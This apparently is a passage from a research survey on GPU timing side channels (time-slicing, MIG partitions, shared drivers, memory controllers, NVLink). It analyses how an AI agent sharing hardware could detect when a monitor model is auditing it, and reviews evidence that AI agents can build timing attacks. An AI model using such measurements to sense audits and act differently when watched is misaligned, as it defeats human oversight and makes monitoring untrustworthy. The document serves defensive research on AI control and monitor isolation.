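If a monitor model checks only some episodes, its GPU is idle much of the time, so an operator may want other programs to use it. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* recommends time-slicing, the simplest form of sharing, for services that idle between requests, as such a monitor does. It also warns that time-slicing doesn't isolate the programs' memory or computation.

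### How programs take turns

Programs send work to a GPU in units called kernels, which are unrelated to operating system kernels. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, kernels from one program can run at the same time, but kernels from different programs normally can't. Instead, the GPU gives each program a short turn, or time slice. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* adds that all processes get an equal share of time. Even a kernel that needs a tiny fraction of the chip therefore makes every other program wait during its turn.

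*TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues) measured these turns on three generations of NVIDIA graphics cards and found that none lasted much more than 2 ms. A kernel that fits into one turn takes the same time whether or not another program is active. A longer kernel stops partway, and its total time includes the other program's turn. On one card, a kernel that took 3 ms alone took about 5 ms next to a program running 1.8 ms kernels.

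This delay occurs because the other program is taking its turn on the GPU, not because of evicted cache lines or a crowded memory controller, so dividing up the cache wouldn't prevent it. The length of each turn depends on what the other program is computing. Kim and colleagues timed their own kernels to identify which of 20 image-recognition networks another program was training, with an average F1 score (which penalises both missed and mistaken identifications) of 94.4%.

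Other programs on the GPU made this harder. The score was 86% when the number of background programs was the same during the preparation and the attack. When the number changed, it averaged 68% and fell to 50% in the worst case. Guessing among the 20 candidates would be right about 5% of the time, so much of the signal remained even when the load was unpredictable.

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on a GPU simultaneously instead of taking turns, but they then compete for parts of the chip. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) reports that a program using MPS can slow another program on the same GPU by tens to hundreds of times. A monitor's ordinary work would have a smaller effect than this deliberate attack, but MPS clearly doesn't keep programs from sensing each other.

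Kim and colleagues suggest making all turns equally long. For an audit, this would help only if the GPU also left a turn empty whenever the monitor was idle. Otherwise, the agent's kernels would still slow down when the monitor started work. NVIDIA told the researchers that such leaks are hard to remove without significantly reducing performance. It recommended keeping untrusted programs off the same GPU or separating them with Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides a GPU into partitions called MIG instances.

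### Models whose work depends on the context

Time slices can reveal more about some language models than about others. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for instance, has 128 experts in each of its 36 layers and uses four per layer for each token. The choice depends on the token and all the text before it, so changing an instruction at the start can change which experts process a later sentence, even if that sentence stays the same.

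These choices contain so much information that *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) recommends treating records of them as sensitive data. Whether the choices affect timing depends on the software that runs the model. An "eager" implementation runs each selected expert as a separate piece of work, so a passage that uses more distinct experts tends to take longer. *MoEcho* (2025) showed that another program on the GPU could observe the experts' workload through performance counters and their order through a shared cache of memory addresses. NVIDIA now restricts those counters to privileged users, but any program can time its own kernels.

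### Inferring an agent's approval rule

*PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those timings are enough to learn an agent's instructions. One version of the agent had a rule to ask the user before any consequential action, and the other to act first. An attacker might want to know which agents act without asking, because they make better targets for prompt injection.

The agent was a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, running in eager mode on an NVIDIA A100. Both rules had the same number of tokens, and the agent had processed and stored its rule before the measurements began. It then processed only the task, which was identical under both rules. The neighbouring process never received the agent's prompt, responses or choice of experts. It repeatedly timed a short kernel of its own, which took longer whenever the agent was working.

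In a first set of runs, the agent processed tasks 83 ms faster on average under the cautious rule. On all 24 tasks, processing took longer under the rule that activated more distinct experts. The attack used this difference to identify the rule correctly in 46 of 48 cases. But the order of the requests came from a random seed stored with the experiment, so someone could have worked out the answers without the timings. The attack's analysis didn't use that information, but Fu and colleagues rely on two later studies for their blinded evidence.

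In the first of these, the predicting program ran in a sandbox without the answers and got 47 of 48 right. For the larger study, Fu and colleagues fixed their method, main measure and success threshold before collecting any data, and committed to their predictions before looking at the answers. The study had 120 scenarios, such as deleting files or changing permissions, each in five versions that differed in what the user had authorised.

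| Cases | Decisions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| User had not approved the action (main measure) | 240 | 94.17% |
| All five versions | 1,200 | 91.08% |
| Both rules led to the same decision | 340 | 88.82% |
| The rules led to different decisions | 860 | 91.98% |

The 95% interval for the main result is 90.4% to 97.5%. The third row is the most informative about the leak, because the agent's rule could not be inferred from its behaviour in those cases. Accuracy there was only about three points lower than in cases where the decisions differed.

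The attacker had a lot of help, however. It knew the exact wording of both candidate rules and every task. It had already timed each task under both rules by running its own copy of the model on the same GPU. During the attack, it knew the order of the requests and which ones belonged together, so it could average two readings per decision. The agent handled one request at a time, and no third program used that part of the GPU. The analysis used the complete recording, so it gave answers only after all the requests had finished.

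Fu and colleagues have some evidence that the exact tasks aren't always needed to prepare the attack. They replayed expert choices from gpt-oss-120b as memory traffic on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, and prepared the attack on other tasks of the same type. The attack then identified the instruction from a single request with 81% accuracy. But the test covered only six new software projects, and the model wasn't running on a GPU.

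### The second GPU and the neighbouring partition

For a defender, the controls matter more than the headline accuracy. In the first set of runs, an identical timing program ran on the server's other GPU. Kernel times on the agent's GPU jumped by about 0.13 ms when the agent became active. The largest jump on the other GPU was 0.00003 ms, far too small for the attack to detect any activity. Even when Fu and colleagues gave the analysis the true start times of the requests, it got only 21 of 48 decisions right. That is consistent with guessing, although a sample this small can't rule out a weak signal that would allow an accuracy of up to about 58%.

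The blinded study of 48 decisions included a similar control with MIG. The agent and the attacker shared one MIG instance, while another timing program ran in a second instance on the same GPU and detected no activity in any recording. These controls concern only the time-slicing leak. Other leaks do cross such boundaries, including the one in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026).

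MIG doesn't protect programs in the same instance from each other. NVIDIA allows operators to time-slice an instance just like a whole GPU, and both blinded studies succeeded under that arrangement. An operator who relies on MIG to separate the monitor from the agent's code therefore needs to check that they run in different instances.

### What it costs to observe

The attack slowed the agent severely. Each timing kernel did almost nothing, but during its turn the agent had to wait. Fu and colleagues compared several rates of timing in the larger study:

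| Rate of timing | Accuracy | Agent's median latency | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No answers | 2,504 ms | None |
| Gentlest | 62.5% | 3,790 ms | 1.5 times |
| As in the main result | 93.75% | 7,466 ms | 3.0 times |
| Continuous | 95.83% | 11,846 ms | 4.7 times |

Two programs taking equal turns should each run at about half speed, so a slowdown of 4.7 times is surprisingly large. A likely reason is that software running in eager mode sends the GPU many short pieces of work, and the agent loses its turn at each gap between them.

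An operator would probably notice an agent that took three times as long as usual. At the gentlest rate, accuracy was not much better than guessing. But the attack still found usable activity for 95.83% of decisions, so it could usually detect that the agent was working even when it could no longer identify the agent's rule.

### Padding and a broker outside the model

Padding the experts' work is one possible fix, but equalising the total isn't enough. When Fu and colleagues gave every request the same amount of memory traffic in the FPGA replays, its distribution over time still revealed the instruction with 81% accuracy. Spreading the traffic evenly reduced the accuracy to 48%.

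In another replay, they measured a board's power use while padding its activity to a constant level. Accuracy over five requests fell from 87.5% to 52.8%, but the circuits were active for more than twice as many cycles. They didn't test padding on a GPU. *CipherGenome* (2026) reports the overhead of padding in an encrypted genome model, where the number of tokens sent to each expert could reveal the source of the DNA. Partial padding brought that leak close to chance with 1.38 times as many slots as no padding, and removing it completely took 2.71 times as many.

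A different implementation of the model might solve the problem with less overhead. "Fused" software combines the selected experts into a fixed sequence of kernels. When Fu and colleagues examined the fused version in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, all 360 steps they recorded launched the same 216 kernels. However, they recorded the model while it wrote text, and their attack timed it while it read. Each kernel's running time could also vary even if the list of kernels stays the same.

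Moving the rule out of the model had more direct success. The model always received the same prompt and always proposed to act. A trusted program, the broker, then applied the rule and either allowed the action or asked for approval. The attack's accuracy fell from 95.83% to 37.5% when unanswered cases were counted as errors, and was 47.4% on the cases it answered. All 48 final decisions were still correct.

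The result makes sense because the model's computation no longer depended on the rule. But the broker received the type of action and the user's authorisation as trusted data, which a real agent system would have to establish itself. Fu and colleagues also didn't measure whether the broker's own work on the processor revealed anything.

### A monitor model on the agent's GPU

In *PolicySniff*, the agent is under observation. If a monitor model shares a GPU with code that the agent runs, the agent could instead sense the monitor by timing that code's kernels. No published experiment appears to have tested this, so the size of the leak is unknown.

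Fu and colleagues' simplest result is the most relevant to audits. In the first set of runs, the neighbour found all 96 requests in each of two recordings without knowing when any of them began or ended. If a monitor model runs only when the audit coin selects an episode, an agent that detects the monitor running knows the episode was selected. Finding 192 out of 192 requests is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1.5%, which would put audit distinguishability close to 1. This figure is optimistic for the agent, because the neighbour knew how many requests to expect and nothing else was using the GPU.

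How easy a monitor is to notice also depends on how long it runs. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), a monitor model that reasons before it answers took 33 seconds per call on an NVIDIA H100, longer than the agent's own turn. That would fill over 16,000 time slices of 2 ms each. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a much smaller monitor, also a mixture-of-experts model, with a median time of 19 to 25 ms, or about ten slices. Fu and colleagues' method ignores short bursts, so it would have missed this monitor, though another method might not. But this guardrail checks every request rather than choosing some at random, so its activity would reveal no such choice.

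The agent must also be able to run its own kernels on the monitor's GPU. An agent that handles e-mail doesn't need GPU access, but an agent that trains models does. If only the agent's language model shares the GPU, while its code runs elsewhere, the monitor can still slow down the agent's replies. If the model and the monitor take equal turns on the GPU, replies might take about twice as long while the monitor is busy. The agent could look for this slowdown in the timestamps of its tool calls, although reply times already vary a lot with the length of the reply.

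An agent would have some advantages over Fu and colleagues' attacker. It knows what it has just done, which is usually what the monitor has to read. Its own language model is also normally idle while its code runs, so it doesn't disturb the measurement. But the agent must decide before its action commits, so it can't wait to analyse a complete recording. And if its timing measurements slowed the monitor threefold, an auditor who tracked the monitor's speed could notice.

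If one GPU ran the monitor for all agents, other agents' audits would make each agent less certain whether it was being audited itself. Zhu and colleagues' formula for a shared load gives a D_A of 0.14 for an agent that can count the audits in progress among 50 agents, at an audit rate of 20%. The formula assumes equal audits, but in *The Agent Knew*, the slowest tenth of monitor calls took 55 seconds or more. This variation could make the audits harder to count, unless an agent read more, as in the e-mail experiment, to make its own audit long enough to stand out.

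The 94.17% accuracy applies to a narrower case, in which the monitor runs in every episode and the coin decides only which instructions it receives, such as a quick check or a thorough one. If those instructions were as easy to tell apart as the two approval rules, D_A would be at least 0.88. To reproduce the attack, the agent would have to know both sets of instructions and run its own copy of the monitor on the same GPU beforehand, which would be hard to do unnoticed. If the thorough check made the monitor write a longer answer, the agent might be able to distinguish the two checks by running time alone, without this preparation.

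Keeping the instructions out of the model, as the broker does, could protect their content in this case, but it can't hide that a monitor has started. An operator can put the monitor on a GPU that the agent doesn't use, which at least prevents the agent from detecting it through time slicing. This need not slow the agent down. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), guard models in a setup with two GPUs added no delay because they finished their checks before the main model finished its reply. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) proposes avoiding the GPU altogether by using small classifiers that run on an ordinary processor, but the cache leaks described earlier become possible again if the agent's code uses the same processor.

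## Partitioned GPUs and separate GPUs in one server

Giving the monitor its own MIG instance (a partition of a GPU) or its own GPU prevents leaks through time slicing, but the monitor and the agent still share other components. MIG instances share parts of the chip and often its driver, the software that manages the GPU. Separate GPUs in one server usually share the path to main memory. Researchers have found timing signals in all of these.

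### What MIG divides and what it leaves shared

MIG, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020 with its A100 GPU, allows up to seven instances to run in parallel. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports that each instance has its own computing units, slices of the outer cache, memory controllers, GPU memory, and ports on the network that connects these parts. This separation prevents programs in different instances from evicting each other's cache lines, as Gu and colleagues confirmed by experiment. The attacker on Cloud Run observed its victim through such evictions.

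The instances still share the PCIe bus, which connects the GPU to the rest of the server. Contention on the bus can reveal a model that constantly swaps data with main memory, but a model that fits in GPU memory hardly uses the bus. In first-generation MIG, instances also shared the GPU's outermost cache of address translations, which could reveal what kind of model was being loaded. NVIDIA says it fixed this in its next generation, Hopper. *Veiled Pathways*, by Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), reports channels between instances through parts of the GPU outside the computing units, including one that uses changes in the GPU memory's clock speed.

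### Kernel launches that cross the partition

The leak that Gu and colleagues found comes from memory barriers, instructions that make earlier reads and writes finish before later ones begin. On Hopper GPUs, launching a kernel triggers these barriers, which take effect in every instance's part of the cache. While one instance launched kernels continuously, one kind of memory read in another instance took about 0.7% longer on average. The increase was so steady that readings with and without launches were easy to tell apart.

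Language models launch kernels at a high rate. GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, launched about 19,000 while processing one prompt and writing the reply. A classifier identified which of 20 language models was running in the neighbouring instance from three-second recordings, with an average F1 score of 94%. The duration of GPT-Neo's writing phase also revealed the exact number of tokens in 97.4% of replies between 30 and 100 tokens long. Counting tokens this way requires a model that handles one request at a time. If it handles several together, an observer might see a set of lengths but couldn't match them to requests.

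The leak appeared on the H100 and H200, both Hopper chips. On the older A100 and A30, launching a kernel doesn't trigger these barriers, so the attack on ordinary programs failed, although a cooperating sender could still trigger them in other ways. This may be partly why the neighbouring-instance control in *PolicySniff*, which used an A100, showed no leak. Gu and colleagues didn't test NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips.

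Kernel launches in other instances make the signal harder to read, because an observer can't tell which instance caused a delay. In a covert-channel test, two other busy programs roughly halved the channel's capacity, from 1.57 to 0.77 kilobits per second.

Gu and colleagues suggest two defences but give no measurements of either. One is to combine a model's work into fewer, longer kernels, and the other is to have a second instance issue barriers at random. Combining kernels seems more promising, because random barriers only add noise, which an observer can average out.

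### PAGE404: shared counters and a shared driver

Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found two more leaks between MIG instances on NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, a module that joins a 72-core processor to a Hopper GPU. The GPU can read the processor's memory directly over a fast link. If it keeps reading the same page (a fixed-size block of memory), the system moves that page into the GPU's own memory to save time:

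1. Hardware counters record how often the GPU reads each region of the processor's memory.
2. When a count reaches a threshold, the GPU interrupts the processor.
3. NVIDIA's driver handles the interrupt and moves the page.

All MIG instances share the same 256 counters. A program that reads from many regions takes counters away from programs in other instances, which resets those programs' counts to zero. The instances also share the driver, which handles each page move one stage at a time. The move may have to wait if another tenant starts a program or allocates memory. In both cases, an observer sees one of its own pages move late.

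Nazaraliyev and colleagues first built covert channels between instances. The channel through the counters carried about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors, and the channel through the driver carried about 8,100 with 4% errors. The driver channel worked in only about half of the runs because contention was hard to control.

They then tried to identify programs that weren't cooperating:

| What the observer had to identify | Leak | Candidates | Best F1 score |
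|---|---|---|---|
| GPU program | Driver | 25 | 93.6% |
| Language model | Driver | 20 | 93.7% |
| Program running only on the processor | Driver | 25 | 89.0% |
| GPU program | Counters | 10 | 94.5% |

The recordings lasted between 8 and 50 seconds. For the last row, the researchers modified the programs to keep their data in the processor's memory, because the counters would otherwise have recorded nothing. A monitor model that stays in GPU memory would probably leak little through these counters.

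The driver leak is harder to avoid. Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained a classifier on one cloud provider's machine and tested it on another's. It still identified the right language model 72% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing, using features from the burst of activity when a model loads. They also estimated how many tokens a small model had processed by finding when its process began to shut down. The average error was 4.6 tokens, in a test of only 20 prompts.

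An operator who loads the monitor separately for each audit would therefore create a strong cue. Keeping the monitor loaded avoids the start-up and shutdown, but *PAGE404* doesn't measure how visible the monitor's individual requests would be.

The result for CPU programs is surprising because those programs don't use the GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues attribute the result to a lock on a process's memory map, which blocks page moves while the process is changing its memory. As they describe it, the lock affects only threads of the same process, so it doesn't explain how one tenant's program delays another's. The measured accuracy doesn't depend on that explanation, but a defender would need to know the cause.

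### NVIDIA's reply

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told the researchers it doesn't consider them a security issue. It called the leak coarse-grained and said untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that their attack doesn't need a shared link, because tenants can still compete in the driver and in memory management. Their measurements support this, since the software steps caused much more of the delay than the transfer over the link.

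NVIDIA is right that the leak is coarse: the attacks mostly identify programs and don't recover the data inside them. That limit helps a cloud customer protecting an encryption key, but it is much less reassuring for an auditor, who has to hide the fact that a monitor has started.

Closing the leaks would take separate counters for each instance and a driver that keeps tenants' requests apart. NVIDIA's vGPU software gives each virtual machine its own driver, but it doesn't support the Arm processors in Grace Hopper. Even where it works, a manager on the host coordinates those drivers, so the delays might reappear. *Migraine*, a 2026 paper by Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida, supports that concern. According to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, it demonstrates a leak between MIG instances even when they belong to separate vGPUs. The leak occurs through page faults, which happen when a program needs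 a page of memory that isn't in place.

Detecting an observer is also difficult. Existing detectors rely on the GPU's performance counters, which MIG divides between instances. Nazaraliyev and colleagues therefore think these detectors would probably miss an attacker in another instance.

### Separate GPUs that share a memory controller

A second GPU has its own caches and computing units, but it may share a driver with the first. Nazaraliyev and colleagues expect driver delays on servers with several Grace Hopper modules, though they report no test of this. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (November 2026), Song, Cao and colleagues found that two GPUs with no direct link between them can slow each other down when they use the same controller for main memory.

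A GPU can read and write main memory without the processor copying each byte. A circuit called the IOMMU translates the addresses the GPU uses and blocks access to other tenants' memory. The IOMMU caches recent translations, but if a GPU uses many different pages, the translations no longer all fit in the cache, and the IOMMU has to reread the translation tables in main memory. These extra reads queue at the memory controller along with the data, so a program on another GPU waits longer for its own reads.

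This would explain why the signal follows the number of pages touched more closely than the amount of data moved. In one test, the first GPU always wrote 4 GB per second to main memory. The second GPU's reads stayed close to their normal speed when the first GPU kept reusing a small region, but took about 80 nanoseconds longer when it spread the same traffic over a large one. Read times separated the two cases perfectly in all five runs. The delay grew with the size of the region up to about 24 MB and then levelled off. The amount of data also affected the delay, but only once the region was large enough.

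Four controls helped to locate the cause:

| Control | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy computation or many driver calls by the first tenant | Almost no effect | Neither computation nor the driver is the cause |
| A memory-heavy program on the processor | Delays of up to 210 ns once its data outgrew the processor's cache | The contention is in main memory, not inside a GPU |
| IOMMU translation switched off, then on again | The delay disappeared, then returned | The signal depends on address translation |
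| GPUs on different memory controllers | 0.3 ns of delay, compared with 336 ns on the same controller | The tenants must share a controller |

The evidence for the memory controller is stronger than that for the translation tables. Song and colleagues could switch off the IOMMU on only one of their three machines, and switching it off may change other parts of the data path. They also didn't observe the table reads directly. The processor test suggests that table reads aren't the only possible cause, because a processor's ordinary memory reads don't pass through the IOMMU.

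### What one GPU's tenant learned about another's model

For the main attacks, Song and colleagues ran language models that kept part of their data in main memory (offloading). The observer sent the model no requests and only timed its own reads of main memory. Because a longer reply takes longer to write, the duration of each burst of activity indicated the reply's length. Across five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the rank correlation between duration and length reached about 0.99, where 1 means the observer ranked the replies perfectly by length.

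That figure applies to favourable conditions. The researchers had set the length of each reply, and the correlation covers only runs in which the observer could separate one request from the next. When the model could end its own replies, up to a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. The attack worked in six of nine fresh runs of the three larger models. In the other three, the observer either missed requests, because its normal read time had drifted, or split single replies into several pieces. Requests a second or less apart also merged into one.

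Song and colleagues used the same durations to infer whether a model had refused a request. Their best balanced accuracy was 95.5%, on a small model whose refusals were shorter than its answers. The method didn't work on Mistral-7B, which rarely refused. A monitor could reveal its verdict in the same way if it wrote a paragraph when it flagged an action and one word when it didn't.

The observer could also detect when a model was running. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, a detector that used only past readings detected 9 of 10 requests, and its balanced accuracy over half-second intervals was 88.5%. If a monitor were equally detectable and ran only during audits, a single half-second interval during an audit would give an audit distinguishability (D_A) of about 0.77. The detector relied on a delay of only 6 ns in reads that normally took 872 ns, so the observer had to average many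 reads.

### When the signal disappeared

Song and colleagues found no leak in a production system, vLLM with LMCache, an add-on that stores a model's intermediate results in main memory. They used the AUC to measure how well the observer could tell activity from idleness, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The AUC stayed between 0.495 and 0.497 under four kinds of load, even when traffic to main memory peaked at 8.5 GB per second.

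The likely reason is that the writes came in bursts of about 16 milliseconds, with little traffic in between. In a separate test with artificial traffic, continuous writing at 50 GB per second gave an AUC of 0.85, but short bursts at the same peak rate gave 0.54. The bursts also moved much less data overall, so the test doesn't show whether the pauses or the lower average rate mattered more.

In another set of artificial tests, Song and colleagues found no leak below an average of about 2 GB per second. This isn't a reliable safe limit, because the model with 1.5 billion parameters leaked on a different machine while writing less than 1 GB per second. By contrast, a heavily offloaded and very slow model with 7 billion parameters gave an AUC of only 0.53, close to chance.

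The length and refusal attacks also needed a busy memory system. On an otherwise idle server, the observer had to create that load itself, which an operator could notice.

### Separate controllers and uniform page use

Putting tenants on separate memory controllers was the more effective of the two defences that Song and colleagues tested. On their two-processor server, this meant keeping one tenant's GPU and main-memory data on one processor's side and the other tenant's on the other. It reduced the delay from 336 ns to 0.3 ns, and swapping the sides gave the same result. The researchers didn't measure the drawbacks, which could include slower memory access for a program that has to use memory on the other side. Moving only the GPU isn't enough, because the monitor's data could still end up in the memory that the agent uses.

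The other defence is uniform page use, in which a program always touches the same large set of pages, whatever it is doing. Song and colleagues retrained the attacker against this defence and measured how well it could tell a small task from a large one:

| Memory touched in every task | Attacker's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| No padding | 96% |
| 64 MB | 70% |
| 256 MB | 47% |

The last figure is no better than guessing. But the defence hides only which task a program is doing, not whether it is running. Hiding an audit would require the cover load described earlier, which would keep page use and the amount of traffic the same even while the monitor was idle. Song and colleagues haven't measured how much the padding alone would slow a real service.

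### GPUs with a direct link

Large AI servers often connect their GPUs through NVLink so that one model can run on several of them. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) tested two older systems: a server with eight P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud machine with eight V100s. When two programs used the same link, a 4-byte transfer by one could make the other's transfer take more than 10% longer. A covert channel built on this delay carried about 70,600 bits per second with 4.8% errors. The most reliable covert channel through the memory controller carried 20 bits per second.

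An observer that timed its own transfers could also identify which of 18 scientific and machine-learning programs was using the link. When the programs ran on two GPUs, the best F1 score was 97% on the Google machine and 83% on the other server. With eight GPUs, the best scores were 73% and 82%, respectively.

The second leak came from counters that record the traffic on each link, including other users' traffic. They leaked information even between two virtual machines whose GPUs were connected by an unused link. An observer in one identified, with an F1 score of 88.6%, which of 50 animated characters the other was rendering. There was no timing leak here because the observer couldn't send data over the link that the other machine was using. Zhang and colleagues had created both virtual machines inside one rented machine, so they didn't demonstrate a leak between two real customers.

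NVIDIA has offered a way to restrict these counters since 2019. Cloud customers who choose their own driver can install an older one, but an agent confined to a container normally can't, so an operator can close this leak by leaving the restriction on. An observer could still time transfers. Dutta and colleagues, who had earlier demonstrated cache attacks between linked GPUs in *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), suggest watching the links for suspicious traffic.

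A monitor model that fits on one GPU has little reason to use these links, so the risk mainly concerns larger monitors that run on several GPUs, if the agent can send data over the same links. Zhang and colleagues left for future work later versions of NVLink and the NVSwitch chips that connect GPUs in many newer servers.

### What an agent could still notice

No published study appears to have measured an audit across any of these boundaries. If the monitor and the agent's GPU code run in separate MIG instances on a Hopper GPU, the agent might still detect the monitor's kernel launches. Gu and colleagues' covert channel had a capacity of 1.57 kilobits per second, with each signal lasting less than 0.64 ms. The monitor calls mentioned earlier lasted between about 20 ms and more than 30 seconds, so the agent might notice even a short check, though the monitor wouldn't launch kernels as densely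 as a deliberate sender.

A monitor that reads a long record and answers with one word should be harder to notice than one that writes out its reasoning, because Gu and colleagues found that a model launches kernels less often while reading a prompt than while writing. The partition would hide the text, but perhaps not its approximate length.

A separate GPU would hide the launches as well. If the monitor model stays in that GPU's memory, it exchanges little more than text with the rest of the server, which is far less data than the leaking models in Song and colleagues' tests exchanged. Loading the model for each audit would undo some of this benefit. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. Copying it from main memory to the GPU moves data in the direction that leaked very little, but reading it from disk first means writing 14 GB to main memory.

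Denying the agent access to a GPU would block most, but not all, of these attacks. In one of Song and colleagues' tests, a program running on the CPU detected another tenant's GPU traffic with an AUC of 0.93. Any monitoring work that runs on the CPU can also leak through a shared cache, as described earlier. If the agent's action has to wait for the monitor's verdict, running the monitor on a separate GPU doesn't hide the delay.

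## What AI agents have been shown to do with hardware timing

Human specialists designed and ran almost all the hardware experiments described so far, including the GPU attacks. To sense an audit without their help, an AI agent would have to be able to build a measurement, try it unprompted, and tend to use the result when deciding how to behave. Evidence that an agent meets one of these conditions is weak evidence that it meets the others. For example, a model that writes good timing code on request may never try to time its monitor unprompted, and a model that detects a delay may not act on it.

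### Ability: reproducing known attacks

Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues (2026), in *uGen*, tested whether language models can write working demonstrations of two well-known attacks, Prime+Probe and the first variant of Spectre. Prime+Probe is the kind of cache timing used in the Cloud Run experiments. The Spectre variant recovers secret data and, like *Rain*, exploits processors that work ahead on a guess. In uGen, one agent writes the program and another checks whether it works.

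The models rarely succeeded on their own. uGen then supplied short documents, each explaining a part of the attack that the particular model had got wrong. The framework wrote them by comparing the model's failures with working code that already had annotations, and a human expert revised those that didn't help enough. These are the results on an AMD processor, from ten runs each:

| Model | Spectre, unaided | Spectre, with documents | Prime+Probe, unaided | Prime+Probe, with documents | Documents (revised by an expert) |
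|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 70% | 7 (0) |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 60% | 0% | 70% | 12 (5) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0% | 70% | 0% | 80% | 9 (1) |

A run with documents cost between $1.15 and $3.01 on average and took about four to seven minutes. Success rates on an Intel and an ARM processor were similar, between 60% and 100%. The ranking of the models is unreliable, because seven successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from 35% to 93%.

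Even Claude Sonnet 4, which needed no expert revisions, depended on working code that people had written earlier. uGen therefore shows that agents can cheaply reproduce attacks that specialists have already worked out. Success also depended heavily on the supplied knowledge. On the ARM chip, a single Qwen3-Coder agent with every tool but no documents failed at Spectre in all ten runs. It often blamed noise or the chip's protections for its own mistakes and gave up early. Documents raised its success rate to 50%, and adding the second agent raised it to 70%.

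Sensing a monitor would be harder in some ways. The Prime+Probe test compared cache timings with and without a run of the victim code, and a difference of five clock cycles counted as success. An agent looking for its monitor can't switch the monitor on and off to make that comparison. In the Spectre test, the framework could check the answer against a known secret, whereas an agent normally never learns whether it guessed right about an audit.

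However, GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and the other two models in mid-2025, so their unaided results probably understate what current models can do.

### Ability: measuring an unfamiliar chip

The more recent *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much less help. Its agents had to work out undocumented features of a processor by running experiments on it. An agent would need to answer some of the 26 questions before trying to sense a monitor, including which clocks an ordinary program can read and which cores share a cache. People wrote the questions and designed the workflow. The agents, all running on Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3-Flash, planned the experiments, wrote and ran the programs, and interpreted the measurements.

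On a commercial chip, the agents gave the right answer in 65 of 80 attempts. Public documents describe much of that chip, so the model may have known some answers from training. This is less of a concern for the 83 of 100 attempts that were right on a simulated processor, because Lyu and colleagues changed its settings and hid them from the agents. On another commercial chip, which had no answer key, the agents reached conclusions on 23 of the 26 questions.

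Most of this success depended on splitting the work among five agents with different roles. A single agent with the same tools and retry limits was right in only about 18% of attempts. An inspectee working alone would probably be closer to that figure, unless it can start helper agents. Running the full system would also stand out in the inspectee's logs, because it used an average of 12.9 million tokens and 23 program runs per attempt.

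In one task, the agents wrongly concluded that the processor was fetching data in advance, a feature that was switched off. They based this on finding that reading memory took 6.9 cycles per cache line in order and 15.8 in shuffled order. They repeated the measurement three times with small changes and got the same gap each time, but did not test whether something else caused it. When Lyu and colleagues added a program that checked the evidence against the original plan, it identified a missing measurement, and the agents then answered correctly. Across all tasks, this check raised accuracy by 11 to 12.5 percentage points.

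### Ability: finding new leaks

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, had language models look for leaks that earlier researchers hadn't reported. Their system, SCAgent, searched for signals on iPhones that let an ordinary app infer what the user is doing in other apps. It works in three stages:

1. An agent explores apps and lists activities that a user might want to keep private.
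2. A model proposes signals that might reveal them, and a verifier, also based on a model, checks each proposal against the system's documentation and the limits on ordinary apps. A short test then has to show that the signal identifies activities at least twice as well as guessing.
3. A classifier learns to recognise the activities from recordings of the selected signals.

With Gemini 3 Pro in both roles, 39 of 80 proposals passed. Of the rest, 30 failed the short test, 10 needed access that an ordinary app doesn't have, and 1 was a duplicate.

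Several of the 39 signals were delays caused by contention. Timing a small GPU task was enough to identify which of 100 apps was in use, with 82.4% accuracy. Memory access times alone identified which of 100 websites the user was visiting, with 72.5% accuracy. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time in both tests. The best combinations of signals reached 98.1% for apps and 96.7% for websites. Without the signals known from earlier iPhone studies, accuracy was still 95.0% and 90.1%.

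People did a substantial part of the work. They wrote prompts that set out the attacker's limits, supplied a starting list of known signals, and chose 18 of the activities for detailed testing. They also designed the classifier and modified the phones to collect recordings on a large scale. The signals all came through the operating system's ordinary functions, and the study excluded direct cache attacks like those uGen generated. Contention was a familiar idea, but the models found ways to observe it that researchers hadn't reported on iPhones.

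With only 16 labelled training recordings per app or website, the classifier's accuracy was still around 90% or higher. A lack of labelled audits might therefore protect a monitor less than the Cloud Run study, which used thousands of recordings, suggests. If audits were as distinctive as apps, an agent that learned the outcomes of a few dozen past draws might have enough examples to recognise one.

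Xu and colleagues also submitted an app containing the monitoring code to Apple's App Store, presented as an audio player. It passed review, but they never released it. A reviewer that looks at an agent's code before it runs could miss this kind of measurement too, especially if the code has a plausible purpose.

### From quiet machines to busy ones

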